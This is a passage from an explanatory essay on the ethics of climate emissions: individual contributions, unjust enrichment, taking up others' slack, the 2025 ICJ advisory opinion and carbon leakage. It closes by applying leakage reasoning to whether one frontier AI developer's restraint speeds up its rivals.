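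Leakage through cheaper fuel reduces the benefit of staying at home. For a very small fuel user, the leakage rate calculated earlier is about a third, so staying at home still prevents about two thirds of the expected harm. Only the waterbed effect of a fixed and binding cap would eliminate the benefit entirely.

### Can a harm have no single cause?

A deeper objection is that climate change isn't a harm that divides into individual contributions. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) compares it to the sliminess of oil. (Joyguzzling is driving a gas guzzler for fun.) A quantity of oil is slimy, but one molecule doesn't cause a small part of the sliminess. In the same way, they think, only large groups of greenhouse gas molecules make the climate more dangerous. They also use the example of baldness, since plucking one hair never makes anybody bald, although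 plucking all of them does.

The teaching notes make a related point against Nolt. When you picture an elephant, many neurons together cause the image, but no single neuron causes an ear or a tusk. Something that contributes to an effect need not cause any particular part of it, so calculating an American's share of climate change doesn't show that the American caused that share of the harm.

Vance finds the best support for this view in a case adapted from Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each turn a dial once, and each turn increases the current by too little for the victim to feel. After a thousand turns, the victim is in agony. Julia Nefsky, whom Vance also quotes, says the boundary between one outcome and the next is vague in such cases, so no single act triggers a change. If emissions work like this, an individual emitter doesn't have even a small chance of making a difference, and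 the expected-harm argument fails because it relies on multiplying that chance by the size of the harm.

But the argument works better for pain than for death. We can't say exactly when mild pain becomes severe, but deaths come in whole numbers. Suppose that 500,000 drives lead to one more death than no drives at all. If we add the drives one at a time, the number of deaths must change at some point, so at least one drive makes a difference. If who dies depends on chance, at least one drive must change the odds. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could insist that there is no fact about which drive it is, but that doesn't help the driver much, because the drive might still be theirs.

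Sinnott-Armstrong's original paper relies on a different claim, that nobody can trace a storm or a heatwave to one person's drive. This is true, but it only limits what we can know about the drive's effects. Weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that the exhaust from one car could change where a storm forms decades later, killing some people and sparing others, without leaving evidence. Such changes could help or harm people, so they don't by themselves make the drive harmful on average. The drive is harmful on average because it adds to warming, which makes dangerous weather more likely overall. Broome's claim is about this expected harm, so he doesn't need to name a victim.

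In the 2025 magazine article *Collective Action & Climate Change*, Chellappah also objects that claiming individual emissions make no difference could lead to apathy and defeatism. It might, which is a reason to be careful about repeating the claim, but that doesn't show the claim is false.

### Fault without a difference

Some philosophers think that the driver can be at fault even if the drive makes no difference. Vance accepts that individual emissions probably do no harm, but keeps a limited version of the principle about harmful groups. On this version, it is wrong, other things being equal, to join in when the group does severe harm, you intend or foresee that harm, and you could stay out without great difficulty. The Sunday drive meets these conditions, but the case of the traveller at the airport doesn't, because missed flights are seldom a disaster. Vance adds a version of the airport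 case in which a courier carrying a kidney for transplant will miss her flight if she can't hear an announcement, and the staff have handed out leaflets explaining that the noise may do harm. He thinks it is wrong to say "I wish everyone would be quiet" in that airport.

The $600 cheque is a harder case for Vance. Cuts to programmes for the poor could do severe harm, everyone can foresee them, and a well-off person would hardly miss the money. The limited principle therefore seems to forbid a well-off person from cashing the cheque, which many people will find hard to believe. The test is imperfect, though, because refusing the cheque leaves the government with the $600. Vance also has to explain the point of staying out of the group, since the jogger who walks on avoids taking part but saves no one if the person in the car dies either way.

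Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about a good result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might still fail partly because too few people did the same. Pouring a pint of water into a cart for thirsty people helps while the cart might end up too empty, even if nobody could taste the difference. Once the cart is full, another pint is superfluous. The outcome for the climate is still open and may be bad partly because too many people took drives like this one, so the driver who stays at home helps. A sceptic will ask why help matters if it leaves everyone exactly as well off as before. And even if the account gives the driver a reason to stay at home, it leaves open how strong that reason is. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong already grant that there is some moral reason not to go joyguzzling, but they deny that it amounts to a requirement.

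Elizabeth Cripps regards the world's emitters as an unorganised group that is weakly responsible, as a group, for the harm it does. In her view, the group has a duty to end the harm but can't do so until it is organised, so each member has a duty to help organise it. This is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's duty to press governments, and it doesn't rule out the Sunday drive unless driving gets in the way of that work. In 2024 *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* argued that Cripps draws the wrong conclusion from her own premises, and that the group's responsibility gives each emitter a duty to cut their own emissions. Kawall thinks that political action should come first but that people should also reduce their own emissions.

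Dale Jamieson argues that we will get better results if people acquire virtues, such as moderation, as habits that don't depend on what they expect others to do. If people restrain themselves only when they expect others to, each can find an excuse in what the others are doing, and nobody holds back. Sinnott-Armstrong asks what is vicious about an afternoon's fun that harms no one. The teaching notes suggest that it is wasteful, which is a partial answer. But a virtue such as moderation shows itself over years, so it is hard to judge a single Sunday drive by it. Someone who goes for a drive once a year may be perfectly moderate, while someone who goes every weekend without a thought probably isn't.

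Jamieson's approach also separates the question of which habits we should teach from the question of which acts are wrong. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss inconsequential emissions together with esoteric morality, the idea that it may be right to do something in private that it would be wrong to recommend in public. Sinnott-Armstrong's position is close to this. He allows that we may be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving, and that regular joyriders should perhaps feel ashamed, although he thinks they violate no obligation.

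Marion Hourdequin appeals to integrity instead, arguing that people who believe climate change is a grave wrong, and who vote and campaign accordingly, should also live by that belief. Sinnott-Armstrong sees nothing hypocritical in working for a law that would forbid what you now do, and compares it to accepting a tax break that you would vote to abolish. The comparison seems fair for someone who objects only to the law. But most climate campaigners also object to the emissions themselves, and they may find it harder to persuade their neighbours if they drive a gas guzzler. Integrity therefore gives them a good reason to skip the Sunday drive, but it gives much less reason to a driver who has never cared about the climate.

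## What does a country owe if others emit instead, or do less than their share?

The Sunday driver who stays at home does some good, because leakage through cheaper fuel is only partial. If leakage were complete, it would seem odd to insist that a country must cut its emissions. Most measurements of leakage are far below that level. Rendall nevertheless assumes, for the sake of argument, that leakage is complete and works out what a rich country would still owe.

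Even without leakage, other countries may fail to make the cuts they owe. Countries willing to cut emissions then have to decide whether to do more than their own share.

### The weapons job

Rendall begins with a story that the philosopher Bernard Williams told in 1973 as an objection to utilitarianism. George, a young chemist, can't find work, and his family is suffering for it. A colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist with fewer scruples, who will probably get further with the research.

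When Glover used the example, he supposed that someone else would do the same work. In Williams's version, the replacement does more of it, so George's refusal would speed up the research. This is equivalent to a leakage rate above 100%, which Senator Ford claimed Kyoto would have.

George still has reasons to refuse. If he took the job, he might come to think that chemical weapons aren't so bad, and nobody would take him seriously if he spoke out against them. He should also be suspicious of his reasoning, since people easily persuade themselves that the profitable choice is the right one. Even if taking the job is best, Rendall thinks there would be something wrong with George if he felt no reluctance.

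Rich countries have similar reasons to stop emitting. If they depend on fossil fuels, they have less motive to look for alternatives, and other countries won't listen to their calls for sacrifice. Losing that influence matters more for the United States than for George, who may have had little to lose.

But refusing can look self-indulgent if it makes things worse for the victims. Voters are unlikely to give up jobs for cuts that don't lower world emissions. And if industry moves abroad, money and power move with it to countries that care less about the problem. Assuming complete leakage, Rendall concludes that it might be defensible for George to take the job and for rich countries to go on emitting.

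### Giving up the gains

Even if it is permissible for George to take the job, he may not be entitled to keep the pay. Rendall says George has been unjustly enriched, which in law means that he has gained something he has no right to keep. The usual example is a mistaken payment. If a bank puts someone else's money into your account, you have done nothing wrong, but you still have to give it back.

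George could reply that he gains nothing at the victims' expense, since they would have suffered just as much without him. Rendall answers that the benefit still comes from somebody's suffering, and George receives it. Rich countries likewise benefit from emitting far more than their share, while the harm falls largely on people who have gained least. The complaint is that the benefits are unfairly distributed, so it doesn't depend on rich countries having caused extra harm. People who judge actions by their results can accept it too, because they can count an unfair result as a worse one.

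Rendall rests his case on present emissions because past ones raise the non-identity problem. If our ancestors had never burned coal, different couples would have met and hardly anyone now living would have been born, so it is hard to say that the coal made us better off. Present emissions don't change who is alive now, so we can say that we gain from them. They may change who is born later, but Rendall thinks this doesn't matter. If I take too much of a pie, the next person at the table gets too little, and that is unfair whoever the next person turns out to be.

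Rendall lets George keep enough of his salary to be as well off as in his next-best permissible option, or slightly better off. Every dollar of the salary comes from harmful work, but if George had to give it all up, he would refuse the job, and it would go to the keener chemist, who would give up nothing. If the laboratory pays $60,000 and George would otherwise have $25,000 to live on, he owes at most $35,000. If he gives $30,000, he is still $5,000 better off for taking the job.

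A country's next-best permissible option is to emit only its fair share, the amount it could emit under a fair international agreement. It should give up its gains from emitting more until it is about as well off as it would have been if it had kept to that limit.

If a government says that cutting its emissions to a fair share would cost the country $100 billion a year, it implies that the excess emissions are worth $100 billion a year to the country. On Rendall's principle, that is roughly what the country owes, whatever the leakage rate. A senator who raises his estimate of what Kyoto would have cost the American economy therefore also raises the debt he implies.

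Nobody has yet died from George's research, so he might do more good by campaigning against chemical weapons than by setting up a fund for future victims. Most of the damage from climate change is also still to come. Rendall therefore recommends that rich countries use the money to help poorer ones reduce their emissions, fund energy research, and persuade industrialising countries to join an emissions cap. The *Wall Street Journal* had mocked the idea of taxing Americans to make China more energy efficient. Rendall replies that a treaty needs China, and that paying it to take part might be an efficient way for the United States to meet its obligations.

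Such large payments may not be politically feasible. The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty is viable only if it leaves every country about as well off as it would be without one. Rendall suggests that governments borrow part of the money, so that future citizens of rich countries, who will probably be even richer, share the cost.

The moral argument also has a gap. It doesn't yet explain why George may refuse the job, which does the victims no good, but may not take it and spend the whole salary on his family, which leaves them no worse off than if he had refused. Rendall answers by comparing the moral rules that a society could adopt. People would be miserable if they had to take whatever job did the most good, which is a good reason to let them turn jobs down. There is no comparably good reason to let people in harmful trades keep their profits. Likewise,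 countries should be free to shape their own economies, but that freedom doesn't have to include keeping gains produced at other people's expense.

This answer will satisfy someone who thinks morality consists of the rules with the best results, but someone who compares only the outcomes of George's choices may still find the difference arbitrary.

### Why these victims?

Robert Huseby's *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) argues against the wider idea that people who benefit from a harm they didn't cause must compensate its victims. In Rendall's account, Huseby asks us to imagine two famines, one in the Sahel, where climate change has ruined the harvest, and one in Congo, after its neighbours invaded without provocation. The rich countries could save more lives in Congo. But they gained from the emissions that caused the famine in the Sahel, so the principle apparently requires them to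 help the Sahel first.

If the rich countries had caused the famine in the Sahel, that might justify giving it priority. Under complete leakage, though, the famine would have happened anyway. The rich countries owe something only because they have more than their fair share, and a starving person in Congo falls just as far short of a fair share as one in the Sahel.

One reply is that the beneficiaries of injustice owe compensation to victims of any injustice, so the money can go to Congo. Huseby then adds a third famine, caused by an earthquake in Ethiopia. The broader principle still favours Congo over Ethiopia, even if the same money would save more Ethiopians, because an invasion, unlike an earthquake, is an injustice.

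Rendall accepts that this would be implausible, but denies that the principle implies it. Even if an earthquake is not unjust, it is unjust to leave its victims to starve when others have more than they deserve and could easily help. People in all three places then have an equal claim. Rendall thinks Huseby has shown at most that rich countries could also make up for their gains by helping victims of something other than climate change.

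This is a significant concession, because the principle now determines who has to pay and roughly how much, but no longer who should receive the money. A government could satisfy it by continuing to emit and spending the whole sum on famine relief. Rendall still thinks that reducing emissions is among the best uses of the money, because runaway warming could leave the world permanently poorer, but that is a separate claim about where money does the most good.

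Even if any needy person can be a recipient, we still need unjust enrichment to explain why a high emitter owes more than an equally rich country that has cut its emissions. Rendall objects that if rich countries owed help simply because they could afford it, both would owe the same, and the high emitter would have no incentive to change. A principle that polluters pay for the harm they do wouldn't explain the difference either, because under complete leakage the high emitter's emissions do no additional harm.

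### A wrong stays wrong

Some philosophers would say that George should never take the job. Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, meaning that we may not violate them even to bring about a better or fairer outcome. If an act would violate someone's rights, it doesn't matter that another person would otherwise do it. The District Court of The Hague reasoned similarly when it held Shell responsible for its own part, whether or not competitors would take its place.

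This view fits our judgements about killing. Suppose a gunman shoots a man whom a second gunman would have shot a moment later. The victim is no worse off, but the first gunman has still murdered him. Rendall mentions a dispute about whether George, too, causes what he can't prevent. Harry Silverstein says he doesn't, while Carolina Sartorio holds that someone who acts before another wrongdoer can is still a cause.

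The view is harder to apply to a country's emissions. The gunman violates one man's right not to be killed, but countries are allowed to emit some amount, so we need an account of fair shares to say when a country has emitted too much. If exceeding its share does violate people's rights, the country has to stop, whereas on Rendall's view it may continue if it donates the profits.

The two views differ most when leakage exceeds 100%, so that a cut raises world emissions. Someone who believes in side constraints has to say that the country should make the cut anyway, even though the extra warming will harm people. Rendall would let the country keep emitting and use its gains to reduce emissions elsewhere. If leakage is partial, as it usually is, the cut reduces both the country's emissions and the world's, and the two views have much the same implications for whether to make it.

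### When others do less than their share

Countries also fall short of their shares for reasons unrelated to leakage, which leaves a gap even if the willing countries do their part. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, cites a 2012 United Nations estimate that annual emissions in 2020 would be 8 to 13 billion tonnes too high for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

Many governments made their larger promises conditional on what others did. Australia promised to cut its emissions by 5% from their 2000 level by 2020 whatever other countries did, by up to 15% if they accepted a moderate agreement, and by 25% if they accepted an ambitious one. The European Union offered a cut of 20%, or 30% if others made comparable commitments.

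Suppose ten equally rich states have to cut 100 units of emissions between them, so that each owes 10. If four do nothing and the other six cut 10 each, the total cut is 60. To reach 100, the six would have to cut about 16.7 each. The extra 6.7 each is the *slack* that the other four have left.

Liam Murphy would say that each of the six owes no more than 10. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, which Schwenkenbecher discusses, he argues that people never have to sacrifice more for others than they would if everyone complied. Within that limit, they should do as much good as they can. Murphy admits that the victims will be worse off if nobody makes up the shortfall, but he doesn't think this means the others owe more. He regards helping people as a duty we all share, and thinks one person's share doesn't grow because another neglects theirs.

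*Fairness and Fair Shares* criticizes Murphy's claim that extra demands on people who comply are not unfair, at least in the standard sense of the word. Several of Murphy's critics nevertheless think he bases the limit on fairness, which is the obvious reason for it.

Murphy states the limit in terms of well-being, so the harm a state suffers from others' inaction counts toward it. The 40 units that four states fail to cut cause extra warming, which harms the other six too. Suppose it harms each of the six as much as cutting two units would. Each is then as badly off after cutting 8 units as it would have been under full compliance, so the principle, read literally, lets it stop at 8. This problem doesn't arise in Murphy's usual cases, such as giving to charity, because other people's failure to give doesn't hurt the donors.

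A principle about helping also probably doesn't cover all of a country's duty. A state that emits more than its share adds to the harm, and its duty to stop doesn't look like a duty of charity. So the country may owe the first 10 units in any case. The other 6.7 would make up for harm that the four defaulting states are doing, so they look more like help, and Murphy's limit is more plausible for them.

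### The case for taking up the slack

In David Miller's version of the complaint, the six states already put themselves at a disadvantage by cutting 10 units while others cut nothing, and cutting more would make it worse. Schwenkenbecher, following Miller and others, replies that if being at a disadvantage were enough of an excuse, the six states would not have to make even their own cuts until the other four made theirs. Henry Shue thinks some rich countries were really holding back their own cuts in this way. They said they were refusing to do more than their share, but they weren't doing their share either.

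A better complaint is that the extra 6.7 units are somebody else's duty, so the six states shouldn't have to take them on. Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, agree that this is unfair but don't think that settles the matter, because dangerous climate change violates human rights. Schwenkenbecher agrees and says that what is right is sometimes unfair. If a group ought to rescue a drowning child and some of them walk off, the others may not let the child drown just because they have been left with more than their share of the work.

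Anja Karnein, in *The Journal of Philosophy* (2014), distinguishes the six states' relationship with the four from their relationship with the people whom climate change threatens, which the complaint treats as one. The four are treating the six unfairly, and this gives the six a grievance against them. But the people under threat have done nothing to lose their claim to help, so the six can't hold that grievance against them.

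Zofia Stemplowska argues against Murphy's idea of a fixed share with an example in which ten children are drowning and ten adults are standing by, so each adult should save one child. If one adult easily saves all ten, the other nine clearly have nothing left to do. Stemplowska, who credits the idea to Victor Tadros, concludes that a person's duty depends on what others have done, and she sees no reason why it should shrink when they do more but not grow when they do less.

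Murphy can reply that his principle sets an upper limit, within which people do as much good as they can. When all the children are out of the water, there is no more good to do, so the duty ends even though the limit hasn't changed. Another of Stemplowska's examples is harder for him to answer. Almost everyone thinks we should help children whose parents were murdered, as well as those whose parents died of natural causes. So we already accept duties that exist only because someone else did wrong. It is then hard to see why a second wrong, the refusal of others to help, can never add to what we owe.

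Stemplowska doesn't think people always have to take up the slack. She doubts that they must when colleagues fail to mark their exams, or when other parents don't help to tidy up after a school event. Her case for doing so rests on people being in dire need, as many victims of climate change are.

Schwenkenbecher thinks the case is particularly strong because the harm would be both unjust and irreversible. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so the four states could not make up for lost time later. If they could, the six might reasonably wait and press them to act. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, quotes an IPCC estimate that humanity could emit about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in total and still be likely to keep warming below 2°C, if carbon dioxide were its only cause. People had emitted about half of that by 2011, and whatever one country emits from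 the rest leaves less for the others.

But the duty must have some limit. If nine of the ten states did nothing, the last one would have to cut 100 units, which might be more than it emits. Miller thinks that willing states have good reasons to do more, but that nobody may force them to. Schwenkenbecher asks them to act within their capacity, and points out that all countries will eventually have to reduce their emissions to almost nothing. So a state that takes up the slack is partly making cuts early that it would have had to make later, though cutting quickly costs more.

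In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley partly agrees with both sides. Finley argues that we have to take up the slack, but that those who leave it to us wrong us as well as the victims, which Finley calls "burden dumping". If that's right, the six states should cut 16.7 units each now, and the four defaulters owe them for the extra 6.7. Suppose another 100 units fall due in the next period. The four should then cut 20 each and the six only 3.3 each. If the four make those cuts, every state will have cut 20 in total, and the shares will be fair over time.

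### Other responses to a shortfall

Taking up the slack is only one way to respond to non-compliance. In a different essay from 2016, Simon Caney distinguished six, including settling for a less ambitious target, reallocating the work to those who will do it, and getting more countries to comply. In the example, the world could accept 60 units of cuts instead of 100, the six willing states could do all 100, or they could try to make the other four do their part.

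The last option is plainly the fairest, and it can sometimes justify doing less for a while. Schwenkenbecher accepts that a state may withhold its cuts if the other states understand this as a punishment and are likely to start cooperating because of it. But the other states may take it as one more reason to do nothing, and the emissions continue in the meantime.

Doing less is also reasonable when the effort would be wasted. If someone is trapped under a wardrobe that takes four people to lift, and only three have turned up, the three should look for another way to free the person. Schwenkenbecher denies that emissions are like this, because every cut reduces warming by some amount whether or not the total reaches its target. The six states' 60 units of cuts are worth making even if nobody cuts the other 40.

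### Going first

Cutting emissions before others do is slightly different from taking up their slack, which means doing part of their share. A state that goes first may do only its own share, but it risks that nobody will follow. In a 2014 article on the fairness of going first, Aaron Maltais argued that economically powerful states are best placed to break the deadlock by showing at home that a country can cut its emissions quickly and stay prosperous.

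Conditional promises strengthen the case for going first. If Norway and the European Union each promise to cut more once others do, each is waiting for the other. A large country that cuts more without waiting can help satisfy several such conditions at once. Schwenkenbecher thinks even a small country can help, because its example makes it harder for politicians elsewhere to claim that deep cuts are impossible.

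The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn expects ambitious unilateral cuts to discourage other countries from following. In 2021 the German government proposed a law to reduce emissions by 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040. In *Germany's Ineffective Green Unilateralism*, Sinn (2021) called such action self-defeating and warned that Germany and the EU might become "global guinea pigs whose fate will deter others". Hoel showed that a country that commits to cuts before negotiations can also end up with a weaker agreement.

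Sinn and Maltais agree that other countries will watch what happens to the first mover, but they disagree about what those countries will see. Others are more likely to follow a rich country that cuts its emissions cheaply than one that loses its industries. So a country that goes first owes it to the cause, as well as to its own citizens, to choose policies that work. If it closes steel mills and imports the same steel, it will lose the industry and discourage others from following.

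A country that has emitted far more than its share has a weak case for calling this risk unfair, since it would only be reducing its excess before others reduced theirs. A poor country with low emissions has a much stronger case. It has less to give up and is less likely to be imitated, and a failed experiment would hurt its people more.

### What the International Court of Justice said

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it in 2023, after a campaign that students in the Pacific islands started and Vanuatu took up. The opinion gives the court's view of what the law already requires, though the opinion itself isn't binding.

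The court held that every state has a duty to use the means available to it to prevent significant harm to the climate system. This is a duty of conduct, so a state can breach it through lack of effort, whatever happens to total global emissions. The standard is strict and depends partly on what a state is able to do. The court also said that a state may breach its duties by failing to control fossil fuel production, for example when it grants exploration licences or subsidies.

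The court rejected several governments' argument that nobody can hold one state responsible for a problem with so many causes. It said that where several states have each broken their obligations, an injured state may bring a claim against any one of them alone. It also thought that scientists can work out each state's contribution to total emissions.

This weakens the position of a government whose only defence is that others emit too. The argument that others would have fully replaced its emissions may still help it when another state asks for compensation. The claimant has to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage, and the defendant could argue that the damage would have happened anyway. The court left these questions to be decided case by case.

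The opinion doesn't settle whether the six states owe 10 units or 16.7. Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the court said that these targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A lawyer for the victims could argue that when some targets are too weak, the others have to be stronger. A lawyer for the six states could answer that the states with weak targets are in breach and should correct them. The court did require each target to reflect the country's highest possible ambition, so a rich state may owe more than an equal share, but because of its own capacity rather than because other states did too little.

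### Taking up slack when emissions leak

So far the six states have needed to cut 16.7 units each because no emissions leaked. If some of the emissions they cut move to the other four states, each of the six must cut more: 16.7/(1 − L) units, where L is the leakage rate for the six together. The cost grows faster than the cut, since governments normally choose the cheapest measures first. In the table, cost is assumed to rise with the square of the cut.

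| Leakage rate | Cut by each of the six states | Cost compared with a cut of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7 | 2.8 times |
| 20% | 20.8 | 4.3 times |
| 50% | 33.3 | 11 times |
| 100% | No cut is large enough | – |

At a leakage rate of 20%, taking up the slack for states that do less than their share is expensive but may still be reasonable. At 50%, each state taking up the slack would pay eleven times the cost of its fair share, and half of the emissions it cut would reappear elsewhere. The argument that states should do more because victims are in dire need gets weaker as the rate rises, because the extra sacrifice helps those victims less.

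Leakage also makes it harder to say what a fair share is. If the six states cut 10 units each and 20% leaks, world emissions fall by 48 units instead of 60. The six could make up the difference by cutting 12.5 units each. But the 12 units leaked only because the other four states had no limits on their emissions, so they are part of the slack too, and Murphy would not require the six to make up for them.

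Hohl and Roser don't think the worry about wasted effort is decisive. They think critics haven't shown that extra cuts are ineffective, and Chen and colleagues' review of measured leakage gives this some support. Even if the critics were right, a country could make up for others' shortfall in other ways. Schwenkenbecher counts helping other countries cut their emissions as one such way.

In the example, the six states would spend less by paying the other four to cut emissions than by cutting more at home. Suppose a cut of 10 units costs $100 billion and, as before, cost rises with the square of the cut. With no leakage, each of the six would spend about $278 billion to cut 16.7 units at home. If all ten states cut 10 units each and the six paid for all of it, the total would be $1,000 billion, or about $167 billion for each of the six. The four would also have accepted limits, so cuts by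 the six would no longer push emissions to them.

Rendall reaches a similar recommendation from the opposite assumption. Even if leakage is complete, a rich country can spend what it gains from emitting on getting other countries to accept a cap. But such payments reward the states that refused to do their share, and others may then hold out for money too. The six would therefore do better to offer money only once, in exchange for limits that the four can't easily abandon after it has been spent.

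## How could one AI developer's restraint speed up its rivals?

When the six willing states cut their emissions, they lose part of the benefit because the other four get cheaper fuel and new orders. A frontier developer that holds back might similarly help its rivals by leaving them customers, investment, staff and chips. Some steps in these causal chains are documented, but the claim that restraint starts them is mostly conjecture. Restraint could also slow rivals, since they copy much from whoever is ahead.

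### Customers, money and staff

A lost subscription is the AI counterpart of a lost steel order. If developer A holds back a model, some of its customers may move to developer B, which then has more money for training. The link between money and training is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier is computing power, which costs money. The idea that customers would leave because of a delay is a conjecture, and the effect probably depends on how long the delay lasts.

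A short delay by A wouldn't bring B much extra money. Suppose B earns $2 billion a month and wins 10% more business for six weeks. The extra business would bring in about $280 million, less than 1% of a $40 billion annual computing budget. The effect would be larger if customers expected A to keep falling behind and signed long contracts with B.

In climate policy, the clearest measured effect was on where firms invested. One conjecture is that investors who expect A to be slower would likewise move their money to B. Another is that they would take A's restraint as a sign that the whole industry is about to slow down, and invest in something else.

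Researchers take ideas with them when they move between developers. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, and that others go from smaller developers to larger ones. It is less clear whether restraint makes researchers leave. Someone who wants to work on the strongest model might quit a developer that has stopped training it, while someone worried about safety might join. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, so most researchers who left a restrained American company would probably go to another American one.

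### Chips

Chips correspond to fuel. Leakage through the fuel market is complete when producers sell the same amount at any price, and chip supply may be close to this in the short run because new factories take years to build. Any chips that A declines then go to other buyers, as unused permits do under the waterbed effect. Chinese developers would want them, since Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes these developers as short of chips rather than money. But American export controls limit what they can buy, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Washington announced further restrictions in November 2026. Most of the chips A declines would therefore go to buyers outside China, including A's American rivals.

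Even if other buyers take every chip, capability leakage can be well below 100%. Suppose A cancels an order for 100,000 chips. Rival developers buy half of them and use half of those to serve customers, so only 25,000 go into rivals' research.

Extra chips also bring diminishing returns. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers and assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. In the main scenario, getting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. With Gan's formula, a rival that had 20% more computing power for research throughout would finish only about a month sooner.

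This can happen only if A also gives up its chips, and a developer that postpones a model can keep its data centres busy with customers or safety research. Companies that build competing models sometimes share computing capacity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which is mainly about rivals copying its models, includes a notice about a computing deal with SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models. The deal is evidence that capacity can move between competitors, but not that anyone's restraint made it available.

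### What followers copy

A leader that holds back gives its followers less to copy. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI also describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers in such cases benefit partly from knowing that the thing can be done. (A developer that announces it has a model too dangerous to release gives that much away even if it releases nothing.)

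Followers can also use distillation, which means training their own models on another model's answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, holding the model back would have left MiniMax copying an older one.

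How much that would have slowed MiniMax is disputed. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), called distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy and said that it significantly shortens their development times. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports one of the agencies' examples, that by mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap with American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms and data had mattered too. China's commerce ministry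 denied the agencies' charges and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* why the benefit may be limited. Copied answers mainly give a model a start in a new skill. The developer then has to improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error, and this stage now contributes more to the final performance. Copying from the strongest model also doesn't always give the best results.

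Lambert had already replied to Anthropic's accusations in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. But Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at a similar stage of training.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can help a follower as much as having several times its computing power, but not enough to make up for the tenfold gap between many Chinese developers and the leaders. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) suggests that losing access probably wouldn't hamper Chinese developers greatly. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, which would be worst for independent companies that lack a large technology group's data.

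Both sides have a stake in this dispute, since Anthropic cites distillation to argue for export controls and Lambert builds open models with data from other models. But even if the agencies are right that Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, a delay by one American developer takes little away from them, because they still have its older models and everything its competitors release. New models also take time to have any influence. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to help train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, two of the strongest Chinese models of 2026. So distillation is a much better reason to expect followers to slow down when all the leading developers hold back than when only one does.

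Leaders also copy from followers, or at least American companies copy from Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a press report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. So a developer that pauses can learn from rivals that don't, which would help it catch up afterwards.

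### Less pressure to hurry

Rivals might also slow down because they are less afraid of losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

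If developers behave like these players, A's restraint should make B less likely to take risks, because B sees a cautious competitor and is no longer so far behind. But the evidence for this is weak. In the experiment's planned tests, neither the level of risk nor players' attitudes to risk significantly predicted their choices. The researchers looked at the effects of opponents' moves and players' positions only afterwards. The effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also held only for players who had just played safe. Among those who had just chosen the unsafe option, being ahead seemed, if anything, to encourage them to choose it again.

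In Gan's model, rivals can also slow down. Each of the three developers normally puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable. If one cuts this share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%. With less competition, each of them is more likely to win the market anyway, so it has less to gain from hurrying relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. This is negative capability leakage, but it depends on how much the winner gets. If the prize for leading is small compared with what every developer gets by surviving, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up. Each developer in the model has its own chips, so the model leaves out any chips that a restrained developer might free for others.

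*Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents another model, in which a rival's response to one firm's restraint depends on whether that firm's progress makes the rival's progress more profitable. Suppose that firm A's better models persuade more businesses to use AI, and firm B gains customers as a result. When A stops improving its models, B gains less from continuing, so it stops earlier than it otherwise would. If B's gains don't depend on A's progress in this way, A's decision to stop doesn't affect when B stops.

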